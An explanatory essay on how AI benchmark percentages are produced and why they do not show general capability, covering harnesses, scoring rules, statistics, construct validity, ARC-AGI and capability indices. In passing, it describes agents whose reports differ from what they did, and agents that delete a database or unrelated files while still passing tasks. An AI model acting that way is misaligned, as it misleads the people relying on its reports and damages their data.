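# Benchmark percentages and general capability: how to read and report AI test results

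## What goes into a benchmark percentage

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring a system's answers or actions. A task is a single question or problem with a stated condition for success. An attempt, also called a run, rollout or trial, is one try by one system at one task. Scoring the attempts produces the system's benchmark score, usually the percentage of tasks it passed. Developers publish these percentages when they release a new model, and researchers, buyers and officials use them to judge how good the model is and how fast the field is advancing.

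The meanings of "evaluation" and "benchmark" are not quite settled. In its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, uses "evaluation" to mean a set of tasks. The guide adds that other people call the set a benchmark and reserve "evaluation" for the whole activity of testing. Readers should therefore check which sense a writer intends.

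### From question sets to agents

The older kind of benchmark resembles an exam. GPQA-Diamond, a widely used example, has 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each. The tester sends the model a question, finds the chosen letter in the reply and compares it with the answer key. MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, and HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, also use one prompt, one response and one check for each question.

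*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) traces the move from these question sets to tests of agents. An agent is a system that repeatedly takes in information, acts, looks at the result and chooses its next step. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a bug report from a real Python project and the project's code, and the agent passes only if its changes make the failing tests succeed without breaking anything else. WebArena tests agents in a web browser, OSWorld on a whole desktop computer, and Terminal-Bench on the command line.

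Grading an agent is harder than grading an exam, partly because an early mistake can spoil everything after it, and partly because an agent's report can differ from what it did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may finish by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To book a flight or repair a program, it needs a harness, the software that gives the model prompts, tools and memory and carries out its actions. The model, harness and settings make up the system, and a benchmark score measures the whole system.

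### Six inputs to one number

*Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a guide for readers of launch announcements, treats a score as the output of a function with four inputs: the model, its settings, the harness and the scoring. Tasks and budget deserve places of their own, because testers vary those too:

score = f(model, settings, harness, tasks, scoring rule, budget)

Change any one of the six and the percentage can move while the other five stay as they were.

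"Model" has to mean an exact version, and it matters whose servers run it. For *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, tested several openly available models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosting companies and held everything else constant. Every model's score varied with the host, because some hosts refused requests when traffic was heavy, some returned empty or truncated replies, and a few responses timed out. Epoch AI counted those errors as failures here, which it does not normally do, so the gaps are larger than a careful tester would publish.

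The settings are the values that a tester fixes before the model starts. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. Reasoning effort controls how much the model thinks before it answers or acts. More thinking uses more tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes and that providers use to measure and price its use. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, higher effort generally improves performance and costs more. A setting can also fail without anyone noticing. In Epoch AI's test, one host never received the reasoning-effort instruction for OpenAI's gpt-oss model, and the model performed the same at all three effort levels.

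The harness can have a large effect on the score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on SWE-bench Pro, another set of software engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. That gap is about twice the spread among six leading models in the standardised harness, which all scored between 41.0% and 45.9%. Zhang and colleagues took these figures from a public leaderboard and did not run the comparison themselves, and other differences between the two runs may have contributed to the gap.

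Two testers who name the same benchmark may not have used the same tasks. When OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on SWE-bench Verified, it ran only 477 of the 500 problems because the other 23 caused problems on its infrastructure. A system that solves 334 of the 477 scores 70% if the tester leaves out the 23, but 67% if the tester counts them as failures.

The scoring rule decides what an attempt is worth. *Harness-Bench* (2026) works through one in which an agent has to clean up a file of sales data. The benchmark divides the job into parts, each with a weight, and the weights sum to one:

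score for the task = safety gate × sum of the weights of the parts passed

The agent earns 0.79 because it gets everything right except the report, which has a weight of 0.21. The safety gate is 1 if the agent has stayed within its limits and 0 if it has, for instance, disclosed sensitive data or tampered with a protected file. If the gate is 0, the same clean-up earns nothing. It would also earn nothing under a plain pass-or-fail rule, because the report is wrong. A rule can also misjudge good work. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off.

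The last factor is the budget, which is the maximum number of tokens, actions or attempts, or amount of money or time, that a system may use on a task. Epoch AI found that the larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA-Diamond and that several hosts allow fewer, so it dropped those hosts. If it had kept them, the model would have gotten some questions wrong because it ran out of tokens before finishing its answers.

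### "System X passed 62% of 100 tasks"

Take an invented announcement: "System X passed 62% of 100 tasks." It looks complete, and a reader could put it straight into a chart.

The reader does not know which tasks these were, which version of them was used, whether the system had one attempt at each task or ten, or whether it spent ten cents on a task or two hundred dollars. The reader also does not know how the 38 failures happened. Some may have been near misses. In others, the system may have given up at once, or the testing machine may have crashed. In one, the system may have wiped a customer's records. The 62 successes are just as hard to interpret, because many benchmarks check only for a correct result, not for damage along the way. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* points out that an agent that deletes a database and then returns working code still passes.

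Now add some detail, also invented. The testing machine crashed on 5 of the 38 failed tasks before the model had done anything. In 4 of the 62 successes the agent deleted files that had nothing to do with the task. A second attempt at the 33 genuine failures would succeed on 9 of them. Here are four percentages that a tester could defend:

| Choice made by the tester | Calculation | Published score |
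|---|---|---|
| One attempt; a crash counts as a failure | 62 of 100 | 62% |
| One attempt; tasks with a crash drop out | 62 of 95 | 65% |
| Two attempts, either may succeed; tasks with a crash drop out | 71 of 95 | 75% |
| One attempt; a crash or an unrelated deletion counts as a failure | 58 of 100 | 58% |

Every row uses the same model, settings and harness, yet one honest tester could publish 58% and another 75%, each with a sensible reason. The 75% is what papers call pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. The stricter pass^k requires all k attempts to succeed.

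In October 2024, Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and claimed it scored 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. It attributed the gap to differences in settings, but could not trace it further because testers often do not report the prompt and temperature they used. Epoch AI has since found that developers' scores on this benchmark agree with independent runs, so a ten-point gap should not be considered normal for a simple question set, though small differences persist. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for a gpt-oss model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, but with only 198 questions that spread was not statistically significant. Repeating the test with the same settings produced about as much variation.

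### Three statements in one percentage

People who quote the 62% tend to conflate three claims: that System X passed 62% of these tasks, that it would pass similar tasks about as often, and that it is generally capable. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before it.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names the quantities behind the two narrower claims. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The two averages are often similar, but their uncertainties differ, for reasons the example of System X shows.

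Suppose System X always passes 50 of the 100 tasks, never passes 26, and passes the other 24 half the time. Its expected score is 62%. If someone repeats the whole test, only those 24 tasks can change the score, and the standard deviation across repeats is √(24 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 2.4 tasks. Nearly all repeats will give a score between 57% and 67%.

Estimating the system's accuracy on similar tasks adds another source of error, because a different hundred tasks might have been easier or harder. The usual standard error for a proportion is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100), or about 4.9 points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 52% to 72%. This is twice as wide as the interval for the original hundred tasks, although the system and its results are the same. NIST found the same pattern in its data on 22 models, where some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized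 accuracy. A company can therefore be right that its model beat a rival on a benchmark, yet have little reason to expect it to win on another hundred similar tasks.

Even the wider interval assumes that the 100 tasks are a representative sample of similar tasks. Benchmark builders seldom choose tasks at random. They use tasks that they can find or write and that they can grade. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automatic grading favours abilities that a machine can easily score.

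Whether System X is generally capable depends on construct validity, which is whether passing such tasks is evidence of the broad ability at all. Neither kind of interval measures this, and running the same hundred tasks a thousand times would not help settle it.

All three claims also have a subject, and readers can easily confuse one subject with another. Zhang and colleagues observe that people read a single score as a fact about the model when comparing papers, about the benchmark when tracking progress in the field, and about the agent when deciding what to deploy. They hold that only the reading about the agent is well defined, because the model and harness produced the score together. That seems too strict for question sets with a short prompt and no tools, where there is little harness, but it is a sound default for agents.

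### The publisher and the judge

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide in January 2026. The guide is mainly for technical staff who run tests at AI developers, companies that deploy AI and independent evaluators. NIST also asked for comments from people who use the resulting reports, including business decision-makers, procurement specialists and engineers who build models into products.

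The publisher chose most of the six inputs and can usually look up the rest, so it can state them all in a few lines. The judge has only what the publisher wrote down, and must work out from that which of the three claims the number supports. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) proposes that a report identify both the model and the harness, then give the pair's task performance, resource use and safety outcomes under a stated environment, budget and protocol. For System X, the publisher might write: "System X, using this model version at high reasoning effort in this harness, passed 62 of the 100 tasks in version 2 of the benchmark, with one attempt and at most two dollars per task. Five of the failures were machine crashes, and in four of the passing attempts the agent deleted unrelated files."

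## Why a high score does not show general capability

Suppose the 100 tasks are software repairs and the publisher of System X has reported the test in full. To conclude from the 62% score that System X is generally capable, readers have to accept three more claims, none of which the score alone supports.

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| System X passed 62 of these 100 repairs | The scoring was sound |
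| It would pass about 62% of similar repairs | The 100 tasks are a representative sample of a kind of repair that somebody has defined |
| It is good at software engineering | Repairs like these call on the main parts of that ability, and a system cannot pass them in some other way |
| It is generally capable | Systems that do well on repairs also do well on very different tasks, including ones that nobody prepared them for |

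Statistics can help assess the claim about similar repairs. The claims about software engineering and general capability also need an explanation of what the ability is and evidence from other kinds of tasks.

### The choice of tasks

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns one grid into the other, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In late 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% at an estimated cost of $200 per task, and 88% at about $20,000 per task. The o3 model scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025 with the same format but with several interacting rules in many of the puzzles.

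The 88% and the 3% belong to different systems, so the drop between them is misleading. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) compare the same systems on both benchmarks. The version of o3 that OpenAI released, at medium reasoning effort, scored 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. The seven systems in the comparison scored between 17% and 56% on ARC-AGI-1 and between 0.9% and 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues treat any score below 5% on ARC-AGI-2 as noise.

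The newer puzzles are harder for people too. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task. Still, at least two members of the public solved each task in ARC-AGI-2, partly because Chollet and colleagues dropped the tasks that fewer than two people solved.

A reader in May 2025 could have called o3 halfway to human reasoning or nowhere near it, depending on whether they looked at its score on ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2. The low score did not show a lasting limit on AI either, since GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scores 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

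Astra's own results are just as uneven on other tests. These figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model, which compares it with models from Anthropic and Google:

| Benchmark | OpenAI's category | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Academic | 97.6% | 87.8% | – |
| GPQA Diamond | Academic | 96.0% | 93.7% | 95.3% |
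| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Academic | 57.2% | 65.0% | – |
| DeepSWE | Coding | 74.1% | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 57.9% | 55.8% | 19.1% |
| GeneBench Pro | Science and health | 37.1% | – | – |

None of these figures measures Astra's general capability. They differ partly because the builders made some tests harder than others. If a builder removes the easiest half of a test's questions, every model's score falls even though the models haven't changed.

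Difficulty alone cannot explain why the order of the models changes from one benchmark to another. Fable 5.1 trails Astra by almost ten points on FrontierMath but leads it by almost eight on Humanity's Last Exam. On two coding benchmarks, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0, Gemini 3.8 Flash trails Astra by 0.3 and 38.8 points respectively. Some of this may come from differences in setup, since OpenAI reports the best score at any effort level and did not run every test itself. Still, the measured gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Astra at coding depends heavily on which benchmark is used. An average would depend on how many benchmarks of each kind the publisher included.

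### What "intelligence" would have to mean

People who infer general capability from a score usually have some idea of intelligence in mind. Two influential attempts to define intelligence precisely measure different things.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence by performance across all environments. An agent sends actions to an environment, and the environment sends back observations and rewards. One of their examples is a game in which the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one. If they are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. The agent's value in an environment is the total reward it can expect there, and no environment may pay out more than 1 in total. The measure adds up these values:

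Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The formula defines the intelligence of an agent π as the sum of its expected rewards V in all environments that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million.

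The sum needs weights because there are infinitely many environments and it cannot count them all equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but 58 would be wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor.

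A benchmark contributes almost nothing to this sum. A thousand bits is about 125 characters of text, shorter than most bug reports. If each of System X's 100 repairs takes at least a thousand bits to describe, their combined weight is below 10^−299, and passing all of them instead of none would change Υ by less than that. The score might still be evidence of how System X performs elsewhere, but that needs a separate argument. A tester also can't work out the whole sum. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that it is computable only asymptotically, meaning that a program can keep getting closer to the value but never finish, and that this makes a practical test hard to build.

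*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that a high level of skill reveals little about a system's ability to learn, because developers can raise its skill by building in knowledge or adding training data. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Judging that efficiency requires knowing the range of tasks, how much they differ from what the system has met before, the knowledge it started with and the experience it needed.

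Two systems could each solve 80 of 100 puzzles, even if one had trained on ten million similar puzzles and the other on three. On Chollet's definition, the second system would be far more intelligent, provided it did not start with much more built-in knowledge. A benchmark percentage measures skill, but not how much training or built-in knowledge that skill required. If developers know the tasks in advance, they can keep adding more of either until the score reaches 100%.

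Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn. A chess program may have no such ability, which is why chess misled people. Legg and Hutter argue that if someone changed the rules, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, would be useless until engineers had reworked it.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions Chollet's definition. It accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence, but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence can be reduced to it. A company that only wants its tax forms filled in correctly has little reason to care how the system learned to fill them in. Chollet agrees that skill at a task is the right thing to measure when that task is all anyone wants from the system.

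### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. They use the word "construct" for a trait that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning or extraversion, and look for evidence that a test measures it. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three influential accounts of what construct validity requires, as they apply to language models.

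Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from a network of relations to other constructs and to things that people can observe. A test is valid if its scores correlate with other measures in the way the network predicts. For a reasoning benchmark, the work would go roughly like this:

1. Write down the network. In a leading theory of human abilities, reasoning shows itself in narrow tasks such as continuing a sequence or solving a syllogism. It should rise with working memory and be largely unrelated to emotional intelligence.
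2. Build a benchmark for each narrow task, and check that independent benchmarks for the same task agree.
3. Combine the results into a weighted reasoning score, test many models, and see whether the correlations match the predictions.
4. If they do not match, revise the benchmarks or the network.

Some studies suggest that language models score very high on reasoning but very low on working memory. The reasoning benchmark may be faulty, or reasoning in a model may not depend on memory as it does in people, and we can't tell which from the data alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. That is reasonable for now, but a researcher who always blamed the benchmark could hold on to any theory of how abilities relate, whatever the test results.

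Samuel Messick and later Michael Kane applied validity to the conclusions people draw from a test, rather than to the test itself. On their account, a tester sets out each step in the argument from the score to its use and finds support for it. A software company might reason that because System X passed 62% of the benchmark repairs, it will fix a similar share of the company's bugs, and that engineers can therefore merge its code without review. Evidence for the first inference does not support the second, which also depends on how bad the mistakes are. Freiesleben objects that this account makes validity very broad and leaves "reasoning" itself undefined. Still, it may be the most useful of the three accounts for a buyer, who must make a decision and may not need a theory of reasoning.

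Denny Borsboom's causal account, from 2004, is the most demanding. It requires that the ability exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. If a model passes a reasoning test because it has memorised the answers, the test has not measured reasoning, however well its scores correlate with others. Researchers who study the internal workings of models might one day provide the evidence Borsboom requires, but so far they have mainly found mechanisms for narrow behaviour, such as adding numbers or recalling facts about one city. Freiesleben considers the causal account too strict for language models and prefers the network account. He concedes that matching correlations would not prove a cause, but a causal structure, if one existed, would produce such correlations.

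### How builders choose and defend their tasks

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) examines two benchmarks that many researchers had treated as general: ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks. The title comes from a children's book in which a Muppet visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world, but whose rooms are arbitrary and whose door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

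A benchmark's contents may be chosen for practical reasons rather than to represent a general ability. The creators of GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, informally asked colleagues to suggest tasks. They received 30 suggestions and narrowed them down mainly by practical considerations such as licences, awkward formats and how much room models had to improve. They did not base the choice on a theory of language understanding, and the final set did not properly cover negation or the way context changes meaning. ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, took its categories from an existing dictionary-like database, and about 45% of its images came from the United States, compared with about 1% each from China and India. Even so, when a Microsoft model beat the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, in January 2021, the company called it an important milestone toward general AI.

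Raji and colleagues conclude that no dataset can measure general capability and that adding more tasks will not fix this. Their two cases, ImageNet and GLUE, support a slightly narrower conclusion. Neither benchmark was a sample from a defined population, so nobody could say what a high score generalised to. A benchmark that drew tasks at random from a defined population, such as all the bug reports a company received last year, could support a claim about that population, but nobody can draw a random sample from "everything". Raji and colleagues want benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks, and they suggest error analysis and systematically designed test cases for broader questions.

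Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models in *Measuring what Matters* to find out how common such weaknesses are. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. A language model narrowed these to 522. Then 29 experts read those, excluded 77 and answered 21 questions about each remaining benchmark.

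| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| The article defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| The definition is contested (of the articles that give one) | 47.8% |
| At least some tasks come from earlier benchmarks | 42.6% |
| The article uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| The article offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Together, the first two rows mean that only about 41% of the benchmarks use a widely accepted definition. The figure for reused tasks is less certain because, elsewhere in the same paper, Bean and colleagues give 38.2% for benchmarks that reuse data from earlier benchmarks or human exams. That share should be at least as large as the share for earlier benchmarks alone.

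Benchmarks that reuse existing tasks can inherit hidden limits. Some take questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that does not allow calculators, so the questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on those questions would not predict how it handles larger numbers, which are harder for language models. A test can also make a model look worse than it is. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, an article for general readers by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, gives the example of a model that is bad at producing JSON, a strict data format that many benchmarks require. Such a model could appear incapable of many kinds of tasks when its only problem is formatting.

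The review is limited by only moderate agreement between reviewers who read the same article. It also covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it misses many benchmarks from AI companies and most of the recent benchmarks for agents. Bean and colleagues do consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they are more doubtful when people treat a GSM8K score as a measure of logical reasoning.

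### Exams written for people

Developers have often reported how their models do on human exams. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, for example, compared the model's results on university admission tests and professional exams with the scores of human candidates. Readers can easily assume that such results mean the same thing for a model as for a person. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) argues that psychologists and educators calibrate these tests on a particular human population, and that the scores may mean something else outside it. The paper compares testing models this way to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. A reading of zero would not mean what it means for a person.

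They make the objection precise with a standard model of a test item:

score on item i = α_i + λ_i · ξ + ε_i

Here ξ is the trait the test is meant to measure, λ_i is how strongly the item reflects it, α_i is a baseline and ε_i is noise. Researchers can compare two groups fairly only if the test has measurement invariance, meaning that members of both groups with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of scores. If λ_i is large for people and close to zero for models, a model can get the item right without having much of the trait.

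A bar exam, for example, cannot test everything a lawyer does. It does not have to, because a person who has learned enough law to pass has usually also learned that lawyers must not invent cases. A model may learn as much law and still invent cases. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a Wyoming judge sanctioned for citing fake cases generated by an AI system.

A model can even match the human average on a personality questionnaire by giving the same answer to every statement. These questionnaires often use a scale from 1 to 5 and score some statements in reverse. If half are reversed, a model that always answers 4 scores 4 on one half and 2 on the other, which averages 3. In one human reference sample, the trait averages ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so this model's score would look typical of a person.

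Benchmarks modelled on exams have a related weakness, because subjects with more questions can count for more in the total score. MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so in a plain average over all the questions, a gain of 10 points in law raises the total as much as a gain of 58 points in chemistry. Sühr and colleagues see no reason why law should be a better sign of general intelligence than chemistry, and think it absurd to say that extra training on legal questions makes a model more intelligent.

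None of this proves that models lack these abilities. A model that answers questions on contract law correctly has some skill at answering them, whatever its other abilities. Researchers also disagree about what should replace human tests. Sühr and colleagues want tests built around traits that distinguish AI models from one another, some of which may have no human counterpart. Freiesleben would start from theories of human ability, because people will take a word such as "reasoning" in its human sense whatever the testers intend, though he accepts that the network for models may turn out differently. On either approach, researchers would have to check whether test items work the same way in models as in people, which a table of exam results does not show.

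### Can scores predict real use?

Defenders of benchmarks can answer that a score can be useful even if it does not measure intelligence. If models with higher scores also do better in practice, buyers can rely on the scores without deciding what intelligence is.

Some evidence suggests that benchmarks can rank models reliably even when scores change on new data. When researchers used new pictures to rebuild the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, another collection of labelled images, the models' accuracy changed substantially but their ranking stayed the same. Sühr and colleagues accept this as a strength of benchmarks. They add that rankings are stable only when the models were trained on the same data, and that in other experiments the results on old and new test sets were unrelated or moved in opposite directions. Competing companies train their models on different data, so the case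 for trusting rankings is weakest for comparisons between their models, which are the comparisons most buyers want to make.

OpenAI tested two models on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. OpenAI worried that the models might have seen some of these older flaws before, so it built a new version from flaws found in the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on it and Sol scored 5.5%. Astra still ranked higher, but its 100% on the original test greatly overstated how often it would succeed on new flaws. Because OpenAI compared only two models, the results are weak evidence about whether rankings generally hold on new tests.

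Good results on a second test set may also not carry over to real use. A company that wants to choose a model for tax forms by its reasoning score should first check that the score tracks accuracy on tax forms, for example by having ten models fill in the same 200 forms. If the models with higher reasoning scores make fewer errors, the company can use the score to choose a model for tax forms, but the result would not show general capability. Only 31.2% of the articles in the review by Bean and colleagues compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

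### Do new kinds of task close the gap?

Chollet proposed a different response, which is to test systems on tasks that developers could not have prepared them for. He designed ARC-AGI-1 for this purpose. Every puzzle is unique and requires no language or specialist knowledge, only basic ideas such as counting and the persistence of objects.

Even so, about half the benchmark may have rewarded computing power instead of the abstract reasoning it was supposed to test. The best entry in the first competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the private tasks, but Chollet and colleagues report that the entries together solved 49%, mostly by having a computer search through huge numbers of possible rules. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) adds that most of the tasks needed only one or two steps of reasoning and that the types of rule followed statistical patterns. The tasks also became less new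 over time. Competitors received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks over four years, and each score could reveal a little about them.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to what Chollet wanted to measure. It puts a system in unfamiliar interactive environments and compares the number of actions it needs with the number people need. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, says in OpenAI's announcement that Astra was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Astra scored 99.9% with two harness settings that OpenAI changed, and lower in the foundation's standard harness. These results are strong evidence that a current model can quickly learn to handle a new environment, and they are hard to explain as recall of stored answers.

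The count of actions still does not measure everything in Chollet's definition, because it starts when the test begins and his definition also includes the knowledge and experience a system had before then. For Astra, that means all of its training. People also bring years of experience to the test, and there is no agreed way to measure that experience and Astra's training on one scale.

The environments are also still one kind of task. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition built so tightly around one class of puzzles may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. Astra's other results give the warning some support. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, and 37.1% on GeneBench Pro. Those tests may be harder, and without human scores for comparison, the low figures do not show that Astra lacks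 general ability. But nobody could have predicted them from the 99.9%. The ARC Prize Foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI). To support such a claim, researchers would need to show, among other things, that models which do well on ARC-AGI-3 also quickly learn unfamiliar work that is nothing like it, such as running a laboratory instrument they have never used or taking over a stranger's accounts.

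## Whether many scores combined measure general capability

A single benchmark covers one kind of task, but researchers have collected results for hundreds of models on dozens of tests. If the models that do well on one test also do well on the others, the combined scores may measure an ability that no single test could.

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI compared benchmarks in pairs using rank correlation, which is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If you know how models rank in mathematics, you can make a good guess at how they rank in coding.

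In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people. Those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, g, to explain this. Psychologists still debate whether g is a real thing in the mind, but Freiesleben notes that most accept it as a coherent description of how test scores correlate. On this view, general capability is whatever makes scores on different tests rise together, and a researcher can estimate it without first defining intelligence or drawing a random sample of all possible tasks. Combining many tests also reduces the effect of flaws specific to one test, such as a wrong answer key.

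### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts this idea into practice. It is a capability index, meaning one number per model, estimated from its results on many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and the slope α_b sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. If the slope is 1, a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. It scores 88% on a benchmark whose difficulty is 2 below its capability and 12% on one whose difficulty is 2 above. With a slope of 2, the 88% becomes 98% and the 12% becomes 2%.

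The formula lets us compare models that never took the same test. Suppose both slopes are 1, Model A scored 88% on an easy benchmark and Model B scored 50% on a hard one. A third model took both and scored 73% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. It is therefore 1 above the easy benchmark and 1 below the hard one, which puts the hard benchmark 2 above the easy one. Model A is also 2 above the easy benchmark, so it is level with the hard one. Model B is too, so the two models are equally capable.

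Real results never fit this neatly. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of what a complete table would hold. A program searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once.

Only differences on this scale are meaningful, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. GPT-5 is 20 points ahead, but it is not "15% more capable". Epoch AI also publishes a curve for each benchmark that converts an index value into an expected score, which is much more informative than the index value alone.

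A single number per model fits the data fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation in scores on average. Ho and colleagues also checked their estimates against the time horizons published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task that a system can complete at a stated success rate. The capability estimates had an R² of 0.85 with the logarithm of the time horizon (1 is a perfect fit). The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62, so the combined number carries information that most single benchmarks lack.

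The index still leaves out much of what a buyer needs to know, including speed and price. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), it uses each model's highest score on each benchmark across all settings. A model's coding score may come from one level of reasoning effort and its mathematics score from another, so its index value may not describe any system that a person could run. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model can get a low value even if it is very capable in its own field.

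Whether the scale has equal steps is also disputed. Epoch AI calls it linear and says that going from 100 to 110 should, in theory, be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) replies in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps in the way a thermometer does. Lewis compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The formula does make steps equal in one narrow sense, because with a slope of 1, each extra unit of capability multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by about 2.7, wherever the model starts. But it is an assumption that these are equal steps in ability, and Lewis is right that the data cannot confirm it.

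The dispute matters most when people use an index to measure the speed of progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found from Anthropic's internal data that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure comes from Anthropic's own benchmark index, and METR warned that this index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. If gaining a point near the top of such an index requires a smaller increase in ability than gaining one lower down, steady progress will look like acceleration.

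### Claudiness

If one number per model explained all the differences in benchmark scores except noise, removing its effect would leave no systematic pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* tests this with principal component analysis. The method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation.

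The main component captured about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so a model that ranks high on it tends to score well on all the benchmarks. The second component had positive weights for agent tasks, such as operating a desktop computer, and negative weights for video understanding, visual physics puzzles and the hardest mathematics problems. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

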